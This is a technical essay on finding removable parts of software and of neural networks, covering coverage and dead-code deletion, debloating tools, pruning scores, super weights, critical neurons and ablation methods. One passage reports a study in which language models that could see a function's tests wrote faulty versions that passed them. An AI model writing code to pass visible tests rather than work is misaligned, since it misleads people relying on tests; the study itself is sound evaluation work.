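If removing a piece of code breaks no test, the code may be unnecessary. It may also be redundant, with something else doing the same job once it is gone, or the tests may not cover what it does.

The easiest further evidence to collect is coverage, a record of which lines the tests run. Google computes it for a billion lines of code a day (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019, *Code coverage at Google*). Passing tests are no evidence about code they never ran. Even tests that ran the code may not have checked what it did, as with the maximum in `delivery_fee`. The programmer then needs a new test that checks the code's effect directly.

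Even a good test can miss what a component does if another component does the same job. Suppose the shop's web page blocks the submission of an empty basket, and `checkout` also rejects one. Removing either check alone changes nothing a customer would see, but removing both lets empty orders through. To detect this redundancy, the programmer has to disable the suspected substitute as well.

Logs from the running system show whether anybody uses the code, which tests can't show. In *Strategic Code Deletion*, Feathers suggests adding a "feature probe", a marker that records each time the suspect code runs. If the probe records nothing, that is evidence only for the period observed. Code that restores a lost database may go years without running and still be critical.

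The programmer can also switch the code off temporarily instead of deleting it. Shackleton (2022), in *Automating Product Deprecation*, describes how Meta retires a feature by turning it off and then deleting its code and data. Switching code off can reveal users whom the logs missed and is easy to reverse, but a mistake disrupts those users. Leaving it off permanently is also risky. Uber's *Introducing Piranha* warns that code behind an obsolete switch may run again if the system that manages the switches fails.

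### Mutants and tests written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to find what a set of tests misses. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a short Python function and its tests, and asked for a faulty version that would pass them. They then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the fault was real.

| Source of the mutants | Real faults that passed the visible tests: HumanEval (164 problems) | MBPP (378 problems) |
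|---|---|---|
| Models that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Models that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

These functions had few visible tests, about eight each in HumanEval and three in MBPP, so larger suites would probably be harder to evade. Accidental faults also aren't designed to evade tests. Still, the result shows that passing the tests may be weak evidence that code works when whoever changed it could see the tests and had a reason to satisfy them.

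Models can also write the missing tests. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model planted privacy faults in 10,795 classes from Meta's apps and devices. This produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests, and the system then wrote 571 new tests that caught mutants the existing ones had missed. Nearly half of the new tests (277) ran no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed.

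Many of the mutants contained no fault. A quarter were identical to the original code. In a sample that people checked by hand, another quarter differed only in a comment, which sometimes described a bug that the model had not introduced. These comments misled the model that looked for equivalent mutants, and it found only 47% of them. After the researchers discarded identical copies and removed the added comments, the combined system found 96%.

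*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) fed surviving mutants back to a model and reached mutation scores of about 89% on two collections of small programs. On larger programs, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) found that tests written by Anthropic's Claude killed mutants at rates similar to those of the human-written tests for Django and Pandas. The tests belonged to different codebases, so the comparison is looser than if people and models had tested the same code.

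Meta has also used models to test particular changes before they enter the codebase. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model infers what a change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. It turns those risks into mutants of the old code and writes tests to detect them. Any test that passes on the old code but fails on the new code is a possible warning. This approach produced a warning for 7.9% of changes, compared with 3.6% or less for tests written without using the change.

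Most changes are supposed to alter behaviour, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault. *DiffTestGen* (2026), which also aims model-written tests at changed code, exposed a difference in 78.2% of the proposed changes it examined. Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 tests, filtered the warnings, and contacted engineers about 41 of them. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. About four in five of these warnings were wrong, but the system can still be worth running because engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

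### Deleting dead code automatically

Google and Meta delete unused code automatically, relying mainly on dependency graphs and usage logs. Norman (2023) described Google's system, Sensenmann, which records each time one of the company's internal programs runs. If one program is in active use and another last ran over a year ago, Sensenmann marks the active program and every library it depends on as live. It then proposes deleting the idle program and any library that only the idle program uses.

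Sensenmann can't treat code as in use just because a test runs it. Google's test system runs every test automatically, so any code with a test would always appear to be in use. Sensenmann instead matches each test to the library it tests and deletes the two together. It often has to guess which library that is from the similarity of their names. Engineers review the proposed deletions and can exempt code such as example programs, or programs that run where usage isn't logged. Sensenmann submits more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of Google's C++ code.

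Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that works on individual functions and variables. In one example, a table links the web address `/photos/` to the code that handles it. The table makes the code look used, but SCARF can remove both the entry and the code if the logs contain no requests for the address. SCARF also searches the codebase for the names of things it is about to delete, in case a program refers to them in text. This precaution leaves some dead code in place, which Meta prefers to deleting live code.

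In five years SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code through over 370,000 change requests. Reviewers caught some mistakes, usually because the code was in use in a way that was missing from the graph, but some wrong deletions reached production. Neither Norman nor Meta reports how often this happened, so the amount of code deleted shows that the method is practical but not how accurate it is.

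### Stripping features that nobody needs

Debloating tools go further and remove working features that a particular user doesn't need. Several of them decide what to remove by running tests. Chisel, for example, deletes some code, compiles the program and tests the features to keep. If the tests pass, the code stays deleted. Evaluations of these tools therefore show how often a deletion that passes the tests is still a mistake.

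*A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023) tested ten tools on 20 programs. Of the reduced programs the tools produced, 36.6% could not run the features they were meant to keep. The researchers then compared the outputs of the 90 remaining programs with those of the originals on the same inputs, and found errors or crashes in 25. Another 39 still contained features that the tools should have removed. Of the 200 attempts, 26 (13%) produced a sound program without the unwanted code, and most of those came from tools that remove only library code that the program can never call. When the aim was to remove working features, 6 of 180 attempts succeeded.

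Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026) measured the mistakes directly in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*. For each of 11 programs, two researchers independently worked out by hand which lines a chosen feature needed, and their answers agreed closely. The team then compared the tools' choices with this reference. The table gives averages over the programs each tool could process, counted in lines for the first four tools and in functions for the others.

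| Tool | Basis for deletion | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | Tests | 73% | 10% |
| Blade | Tests | 71% | 9% |
| Cov | Tests | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Tests and static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| OCCAM | Static analysis | 0% | 80% |

The high removal rates partly reflect the researchers' decision to count error handling and optimisations as needed. Someone who wanted only the main feature on ordinary inputs would count fewer mistakes. Many of the deletions were still dangerous. Blade removed the locks that stop parallel parts of `sort` from corrupting a shared queue, a fault that may appear only under heavy load or unlucky timing. Cov removed the code that `mkdir` uses to report that the operating system has failed to create a directory.

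The debloating tool Blade removed a check from the file-deletion program `rm` that skips the entries `.` and `..`, which stand for the current directory and its parent. When Blade ran its tests on the altered program, the program deleted the test environment's `/bin` directory and crashed the debloating process. Bilal and colleagues argue that more tests of ordinary inputs won't protect code like this, because whether it matters depends on the state of the machine. Tests that simulate a full disk or a failed system call could reach some of it, but none of the existing debloating test suites included such tests.

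## Scoring network weights and finding the few a model cannot lose

A debloating tool can delete a piece of code, run the tests and repeat, because even a large program has relatively few functions. A language model has too many weights for this. At one second per evaluation, testing the 7 billion weights of a fairly small model one at a time would take about 220 years. Engineers therefore prune a model by giving each weight an importance score, a quickly computed estimate of the damage that removing it would do, and deleting the weights with the lowest scores.

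### Estimating damage from slope and curvature

The classic scores start from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which for a language model is the natural logarithm of its perplexity. Suppose someone changes each weight $w_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, estimates the change in the loss $L$:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

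Here $g_i$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss as weight $i$ changes. The curvature $h_{ii}$ is the rate at which that slope itself changes, and $h_{ij}$ is the interaction between two weights. Removing weight $i$ alone means setting $\delta_i = -w_i$ and every other $\delta$ to zero, which leaves

$$\Delta L_i \approx -g_i w_i + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{ii} w_i^2$$

The first term is quick to compute because one backward pass through the network (the calculation used in training) gives the gradient of every weight at once. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, uses the second term as its score. It assumes that training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so it drops the first term. It also ignores the interactions.

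A weight of 2.0 with a curvature of 0.01 scores ½ × 0.01 × 2.0² = 0.02. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 50 scores ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25. If the estimates are right, removing the first weight raises perplexity by about 2% and removing the second raises it by about 28%. Pruning by size alone would remove the second weight first because it is 20 times smaller.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, as Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) explain in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, keeps the interactions. It works with the full matrix $H$ of curvatures and interactions, and adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the one it removes. Its score is

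$$\frac{w_i^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a curvature of 1, and their interaction is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a score of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes the first and raises the second to 1.9, so the loss rises by only 0.095. This is difficult for large models because the matrix of curvatures and interactions for 7 billion weights has about 49 billion billion entries. SparseGPT, a version for language models, therefore solves the problem one layer at a time.

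Fisher information is a cheaper substitute for curvature. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a token:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Fisher information, the average squared gradient, equals the expected curvature if the model's predictions match the data. Squaring matters when a weight's gradient is positive on some texts and negative on others. If the gradient is +3 on half the texts and −3 on the other half, the average gradient and the first-order score are both zero, but the Fisher information is 9. Fisher information also serves as a penalty that discourages changes to important weights during editing.

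### Scores that need no gradient

Wanda, the method of *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), doesn't differentiate the loss at all. It multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the inputs that reach it:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ of a layer to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over a sample of text. Removing the weight changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}x_j$ at each token, so the squared score equals the total squared change in the layer's output over the sample. A weight of 0.5 with $\lVert X_j \rVert = 2$ scores 1, while a weight of 0.1 with $\lVert X_j \rVert = 30$ scores 3.

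A change in one layer's output is only indirect evidence about the model's final predictions. Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025) proved in *ModHiFi* that the final error is at most a constant times the error in a layer's output if the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input. They also found that well-trained transformers meet this condition, contrary to earlier work.

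Subset Fidelity scores a subset of components by how well it can reproduce a layer's output on its own. Computing the score requires no gradients, labels or loss function, only real or synthetic data that resembles the training data. This is useful for open models, whose developers seldom release the training data. In pruning, the method gave an 11% speedup over the previous best on image-recognition models and competitive results on language models.

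The proof gives limited protection because the constant can grow with every layer the error passes through, so a small local error does not guarantee a small final one. Choosing components by their individual scores is also optimal only if their features are uncorrelated, and components with similar functions have correlated features.

### How much the choice of score matters

A weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether it can be removed. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that pruning by size routinely gave the highest perplexity, while SparseGPT and Wanda kept most models close to their original perplexity. However, Wanda raised Falcon 7B's perplexity from 19.93 to 85.68, so a method that works well on most models can still fail on another.

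In a more recent comparison, Datta and colleagues used the scores to decide which weights to protect. They stored most of each model's weights at 4-bit precision, kept the highest-scoring 5% or 10% at 16 bits, and tested the models on programming problems. The table averages the results across both settings and two sets of problems.

| Score used to choose the protected weights | Problems solved, Llama 3.2 3B | Problems solved, Gemma 3 12B |
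|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.2% | 52.3% |
| Size of the weight | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 34.8% | 52.4% |
| Weight times gradient | 35.2% | 53.3% |
| The last two combined | 36.1% | 53.6% |

On the smaller model, choosing weights by size was hardly better than choosing them at random, while scores that use derivatives improved the results by five or six points. On the larger model, all the methods were within 1.3 points of each other, about as much as some of the results varied between runs.

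Heavy pruning damages a model even when a good score guides it. *PIP* (2025) uses perturbed text to decide which layers a model should keep. With 12.5% of OPT-1.3B pruned, perplexity rose from 16.9 to 20.4, and with 29.2% pruned it reached 98.9. Larger models in the same family degraded less. With 31.2% of OPT-6.7B pruned, perplexity rose from 13.2 to 35.3.

Removing scattered weights does less damage than removing whole layers. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work which found that 30–50% of a pretrained transformer's weights can be removed without retraining, but that performance collapses quickly beyond that. Xie, Chen and colleagues repair some of the damage from single-pass pruning by refining the remaining weights layer by layer, without further training. The idea of adjusting the remaining weights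 to compensate for the removed ones goes back to Optimal Brain Surgeon.

### One weight in seven billion

A single weight can be essential even when half the weights can be removed. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies one such weight in Llama-7B. The paper compares removing it with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than this one.

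| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight removed | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Each search takes one prompt and one pass through the model. Each output of an MLP layer's down-projection matrix is a sum of inputs (the neurons' activations) multiplied by weights. When an input and its weight are both far larger than usual, their product dominates the sum and the output spikes. The researchers plot the largest input and output of this matrix in every layer. In Llama-7B, both spike in layer 2 (counting from zero), and the positions of the two spikes identify the weight. The researchers then set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest spikes have shrunk. Most of the models they examined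 had at most three super weights, and the highest number was six.

The spike enters the residual stream and stays at the same coordinate and the same size through the rest of the network. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%. Restoring the spike by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way. Removing the weight also shifts the model's predictions towards very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

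Subramanian and colleagues tested the published positions in five models and confirmed the collapse in all of them. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In Mistral-7B, removing one made perplexity too large to compute. In OLMo-7B, the apparent damage depended heavily on the measure. Perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model's answer on that test is whichever of four fixed options it assigns the highest probability, so a model can sometimes still answer correctly when it can no longer write.

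In five other models, the researchers removed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. The largest weights in one of these models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83). This is good evidence that size does not identify super weights. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that the phenomenon is not universal, because the researchers did not search these five models for activation spikes.

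They also checked whether the spikes depend on the text. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts, and the next most consistent position did so in 63% of them. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B. Either the other seven positions spike without being critical, or the original search missed some super weights. Removing the seven one at a time would show whether any are critical.

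### Small groups that fail together

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest group of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse. They first add random noise to the vectors that represent a short text, repeat this 100 times, and score each neuron by how much its activation changes on average:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|A_s - \tilde{A}_{s,k}\big|$$

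Here $A_s$ is the activation of neuron $s$ on the original text, $\tilde{A}_{s,k}$ is its activation on the $k$-th noisy copy, and $K$ is 100. The researchers then set the highest-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, until perplexity on the text is at least ten times its original value. (Zero is only one possible replacement, and another might do less harm.)

The study appears to use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any single output of a layer's matrices. Most of its critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, so each is one coordinate of what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Setting one to zero removes the effect of a whole row of weights, including any super weight in that row.

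Across 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, the search needed between 3 and 45 neurons, and 18 of the models needed 13 or fewer. Being larger did not protect a model, since three neurons were enough for Qwen2.5-72B, while Qwen2.5-32B needed 45. In three models of about 70 billion weights, scores on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming all fell to zero.

Collapse came abruptly. In two small Llama models, each with four critical neurons, the researchers tried every combination.

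| Critical neurons set to zero | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | At most 18.5 | At most 13.7 |
| Any two | At most 19.7 | At most 14.2 |
| Any three | At most 24.9 | At most 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

An engineer who tested these neurons one at a time would have classed all four as dispensable.

A related experiment shows why a Taylor score could miss them. In Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers scaled down the activations of seven critical neurons instead of removing them. Perplexity stayed at about 5.5 at 80% of normal strength, then rose to 6.1 at 50%, 2,194 at 30%, and nearly 4 million at zero. A Taylor expansion uses the slope and curvature at full strength, where the curve is almost flat, so it gives little indication of the sharp rise below half strength. Reversing the sign of the activations while keeping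 their size raised perplexity only to 25.8, which suggests that the model depends more on their size than on their sign.

The figure of 3 to 45 neurons depends on the definition of collapse. If collapse means a tenfold rise in perplexity, Qwen2.5-32B has 45 critical neurons. If it means a hundredfold rise, the search had still not reached the threshold after 1,000 neurons. Qwen's perplexity in the main experiment reached only about 100, compared with 6 × 10²¹ for Gemma-7B, so the two collapses are hardly comparable. The search is also greedy, meaning it only adds the next neuron on the list, so it may miss a smaller critical group.

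The identity of the neurons was much more stable. In one model, the search always found the same three neurons across several kinds of text in five languages. Fine-tuned versions of a model also collapsed when they lost the neurons found in another version of it. Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights from several models without effect, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qin and colleagues found critical groups of 4, 4 and 11 neurons in the instruction-tuned versions of these three models, so the models probably have a few parts they cannot lose, but these are not the largest weights.

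### Weight times gradient

The critical parts described so far came from searches for unusual activations. Datta and colleagues went back to the first term of the Taylor expansion. They score each weight by

$$-w_i \, g_i$$

and call this the weight-adjusted gradient. It measures sensitivity to relative change: if a weight grows by 1%, the loss changes by about −0.01 times the score. A large weight with a tiny gradient scores low, and so does a tiny weight with a large gradient.

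The researchers set the most extreme weights to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, and tested the models on programming, mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Removing at most 0.0002% of the weights made the models collapse or begin to collapse. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing about 1,500 weights reduced the score to nearly zero on most tests. Removing the same number chosen by weight alone or gradient alone did not consistently have this effect.

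After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3 4B answered a word problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name endlessly. Other damage was less obvious. In one case the model wrote a solution fluent enough to pass a check for garbled text, but it divided $20 among three children instead of four because it left out Greg.

These results suggest that the size of the score helps identify sensitive weights, but its sign did not predict the effect of removing them. In theory, removing a weight with a positive score should raise the loss, and removing one with a negative score should lower it, but both kinds of removal made the models collapse. The estimate is valid for small changes, whereas setting a weight to zero changes it by 100%, and the experiment did this to thousands of weights at once without accounting for their interactions.

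The 1,500 weights removed to make Llama 3.2 3B fail also can't be compared directly with the four neurons that were enough for Qin and colleagues. Four down-projection outputs in that model involve about 33,000 weights, although most probably contribute little. The two studies also measured failure differently, one by correct answers and the other by perplexity.

### Experts that a model cannot lose

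Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each MLP layer contains many smaller MLPs, the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Since each token leaves most experts unused, they are an obvious target for pruning. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) removed experts that contributed little and found that performance held steady or improved.

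A few experts produce far larger values than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked experts by the largest value their down-projections produced. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts reached 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest reached 63.5. They call an expert a super expert if its largest output is in the top 0.5%, is more than a tenth of the model's maximum, and comes from a layer where huge values build up in the residual stream. They then removed the super experts and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen experts.

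| Model and measure | Original | Random experts removed | Super experts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity | 8.70 | 8.71 | 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 88.0% | 89.0% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, perplexity | 3.33 | 3.35 | 5.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.6% | 98.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 79.3% | 77.7% | 0% |

Removing 10 of DeepSeek-R1's more than 15,000 experts left it unable to solve the mathematics problems in MATH-500 and AIME 2024. On nearly every MATH-500 problem, it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Yet its perplexity was still lower than that of the unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B. A small error at each token may have little effect on perplexity, which scores each prediction given correct preceding text, but a reasoning model has to build on thousands of tokens it generated itself.

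Removing the super experts seems to damage the model by disrupting its attention layers. In most language models, attention heads give much of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and this token is called an attention sink. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router sends the first token strongly to the super experts, which produce the huge values that make it a sink. Removing these experts cut the attention that the token received by about 90%. The three experts build up the values over three successive layers, whereas models without experts usually do so in one.

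### Why the studies point to different layers

| Study | Component | Search method | Where the critical ones are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Single weights | Activation spikes | Down-projection, mostly in the first few layers |
| Su and colleagues | Experts | Largest down-projection outputs | First few layers |
| Qin and colleagues | Matrix outputs | Sensitivity to noise | Mostly down-projection, in the first and last layers |
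| Datta and colleagues | Single weights | Weight times gradient | Mostly the last layers |

Part of the disagreement comes from the search methods. Once a huge value enters the residual stream it stays there, so a search for where it first appears tends to end in the early layers. Su and colleagues also found experts with extreme outputs in the final layers, but their definition excludes these experts because they don't help create the lasting values. A ranking by sensitivity to noise has no such filter, so it can pick out any neuron whose activation varies widely, in early or late layers.

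Another reason gradients favour the end of the network is that weights in the last layers act almost directly on the scores for the next token, so a few of them can have extreme gradients. Datta and colleagues found higher average scores in the early and middle layers, but most of the highest individual scores were in the last ones. There may be two ways to destroy a model, either by removing a value that every later layer relies on or by corrupting the final step from the residual stream to words. Researchers could test this by removing the weights on each study's list from the same model, then checking how far the lists overlap and whether the failures look alike.

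An engineer who protects only the first few layers could miss some of the critical weights. Yu and colleagues write that the super weight is always in an early layer, but their directory includes layer 10 of Llama-30B and layers 7 and 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. In OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers, the nine positions that always spiked ranged from layer 1 to layer 12.

### Why averages hide them

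Even if every weight in Llama-7B had a perfect score, averaging the scores over each matrix to decide which matrices to compress would hide the super weight. Removing this weight raises the loss by about 5.4, but its matrix has about 45 million weights, so it adds only about 0.0000001 to the matrix's average, far too little to change the matrix's rank. The matrix's maximum score would reveal it.

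Random trials have the same weakness. If an engineer deletes a random 1% of the weights, the super weight remains in 99 trials out of 100. Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random neurons from the up-projections of Llama-3.2-1B in 100 trials. The intact model's perplexity was 17.9. After removal, the mean was 113 and the standard deviation was 191. Since removal seldom improves perplexity, a spread that wide means most trials did fairly little harm and a few did a great deal.

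Counting how often the router uses an expert may mislead in the same way. A super expert matters most for the first token, so it could be essential to every text yet process only a small share of tokens.

### What a protected list can promise

Engineers can find super weights or super experts in minutes and leave them alone while they compress the rest of the model. When Yu and colleagues stored OLMo-7B's weights and activations at 8-bit precision, its perplexity rose from 7.51 to 8.70. It rose only to 7.80 when they kept the exact value of the huge activation, which is a single number in each set of activations. The studies found super weights, critical neurons and super experts in the same places before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so the list stays valid for a fine-tuned model, but a different model needs its own search.

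A listed weight can stop working even if it is left untouched. A super weight works by multiplying an unusually large input from one neuron in the same MLP layer. If a pruning tool deletes that neuron's row of the up-projection, the input and the resulting spike both become zero, although the super weight hasn't changed. The protected list therefore also has to include the neuron that feeds the weight and the coordinate the weight writes to.

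Weights that are not on a protected list can still matter. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights from Llama-7B lowered average accuracy by less than one point, but accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 73.5% to 69.9%. The searches look for weights whose removal causes total collapse, so they would miss a weight that matters only for one language or one rare task.

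The lists come from removal experiments, and they are a poor guide to which weights to retrain. Subramanian and colleagues froze all of OLMo-1B except the 100 weights that ranked highest as super weights, and trained those on science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, about chance level, and training 8,192 such weights was no better. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once.

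Despite this failure, super weights may not need to stay frozen. The researchers also used LoRA, a method that trains two small matrices and adds their product to an existing one, so that every weight in the matrix can shift a little. Applied to the down-projections, where most super weights are, LoRA raised accuracy to 68.8%, again in a single run. They report that LoRA needs no special protection for super weights, but the experiment behind this claim froze different weights, those in the attention matrices with the same row and column numbers as the super weights. The run on the down-projections is more relevant, and it suggests that small, coordinated changes to a super weight's whole matrix can be safe even though removing the weight is not.

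## Removing parts of a network and measuring the damage

An importance score only estimates the damage from removing a component. Researchers measure the damage with an ablation study, which compares the network's behaviour with and without the component. The result depends on several choices, including which value replaces the component. In one set of experiments, the choice of value changed the measured damage about ninefold for a typical component.

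### Setting up the experiment

The experimenter first chooses the unit to remove. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two sizes of unit in five language models of about 3 to 4 billion weights. The larger units were whole attention heads and MLP layers (between 234 and 1,188 per model), and the smaller units were single MLP neurons (more than 229,000 per model). For each of six tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, they estimated the importance of every unit on 1,000 examples. They formed the task's circuit, the set of components thought to carry out the task, from the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples.

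They removed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 examples they hadn't used to choose it. Separate examples are necessary because a circuit chosen for its effect on certain inputs tends to look more important on those inputs than on others.

Removing any large set of components is likely to do some harm, so the researchers also removed a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers. They define the necessity of a circuit as

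$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose the intact model answers every question correctly. If removing the random set lowers accuracy to 90% and removing the circuit lowers it to 30%, the necessity is 0.6. With the study's main scoring method, necessity averaged 0.56 for circuits of heads and MLP layers and 0.49 for circuits of neurons.

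The random set has to contain the same number of each type of component as the circuit, because an MLP layer contains far more weights than a head. An exact match was impossible in Gemma 2 2B because its circuits contained most of the model's 26 MLP layers, which left too few for the random set. The figures for that model may therefore overstate how necessary the circuits are. Random sets also differ from each other, so a study needs to draw several and should report the spread of the results as well as the average. Qin and colleagues averaged their random control over 10 draws.

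A random control can't show whether a component is critical to one task or to all of them. Li and Subramani therefore tested each task after removing the circuits of the other five. For heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The results for heads and MLP layers would therefore be of little use to someone who wanted to remove one ability and keep the rest.

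### Damage that the average hides

A component may matter for only a few inputs. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, studied a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down to eat, and Anna passed the salt to" with the name that appears only once. They kept a published circuit of 26 heads and replaced what was outside it with average values. The circuit preserved about 96% of the full model's average margin in favour of the correct name. It chose the same name as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

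The model makes mistakes on about 1% of these prompts, so these mistakes hardly affect the average. Restoring 63 of the omitted parts (particular heads at particular positions in the sentence) raised agreement on the model's mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts. Those parts seemed dispensable on average but influenced particular answers.

Li and Subramani found a similar problem when they removed sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many learned directions, few of which are active at once. On the same kind of name task, removing the 256 features that were important across most prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the features that ranked highest on each individual prompt lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They concluded that the shared features encode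 the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

### What to put in the component's place

To remove a component, the experimenter has to choose a value to replace its output, because no value is inherently neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.8 on English text and 5.2 on French text, and the two languages are equally common. A later layer computes a language score of 10 × (activation − 5), which is −2 for English and +2 for French.

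Setting the neuron to 0 deletes the information about the language, because both languages now get the same score. But that score is −50, which is 25 times as large as any score the rest of the network normally receives. The measured damage therefore includes the effects of both the lost information and the abnormal input. The table compares four replacements by the average squared error they cause in the score.

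| Replacement | Neuron's value | Language score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −50 | 2,504 |
| Average activation | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Activation from a random other input | 4.8 or 5.2 | −2 or +2 | 8 |
| Constant that minimises the error | 5 | 0 | 4 |

Losing the information accounts for only 4 of the damage under zero ablation, and the other 2,500 comes from inserting a value that never occurs. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, so the value is always a normal one, but half the time it indicates the wrong language, which is worse than giving no indication.

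Mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average, works well for this neuron, but for others it can also insert an abnormal value. A neuron that is 0 on half of its inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 5, which no input produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) mentions this kind of objection, along with the concern that averaging removes variation the model may depend on. The paper still uses averages, partly because they yielded more complete circuits than swapping in activations from other inputs.

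Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the effect of a misleading or abnormal replacement "spoofing". To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction on input $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ is a measure of the difference between them, such as the KL divergence. The search for the best $a$ starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent. In the language example, the best constant is the average because the score is linear and the error is squared, but in a real network the two usually differ.

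Li and Janson proved that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. This follows because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage that each possible constant would do, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

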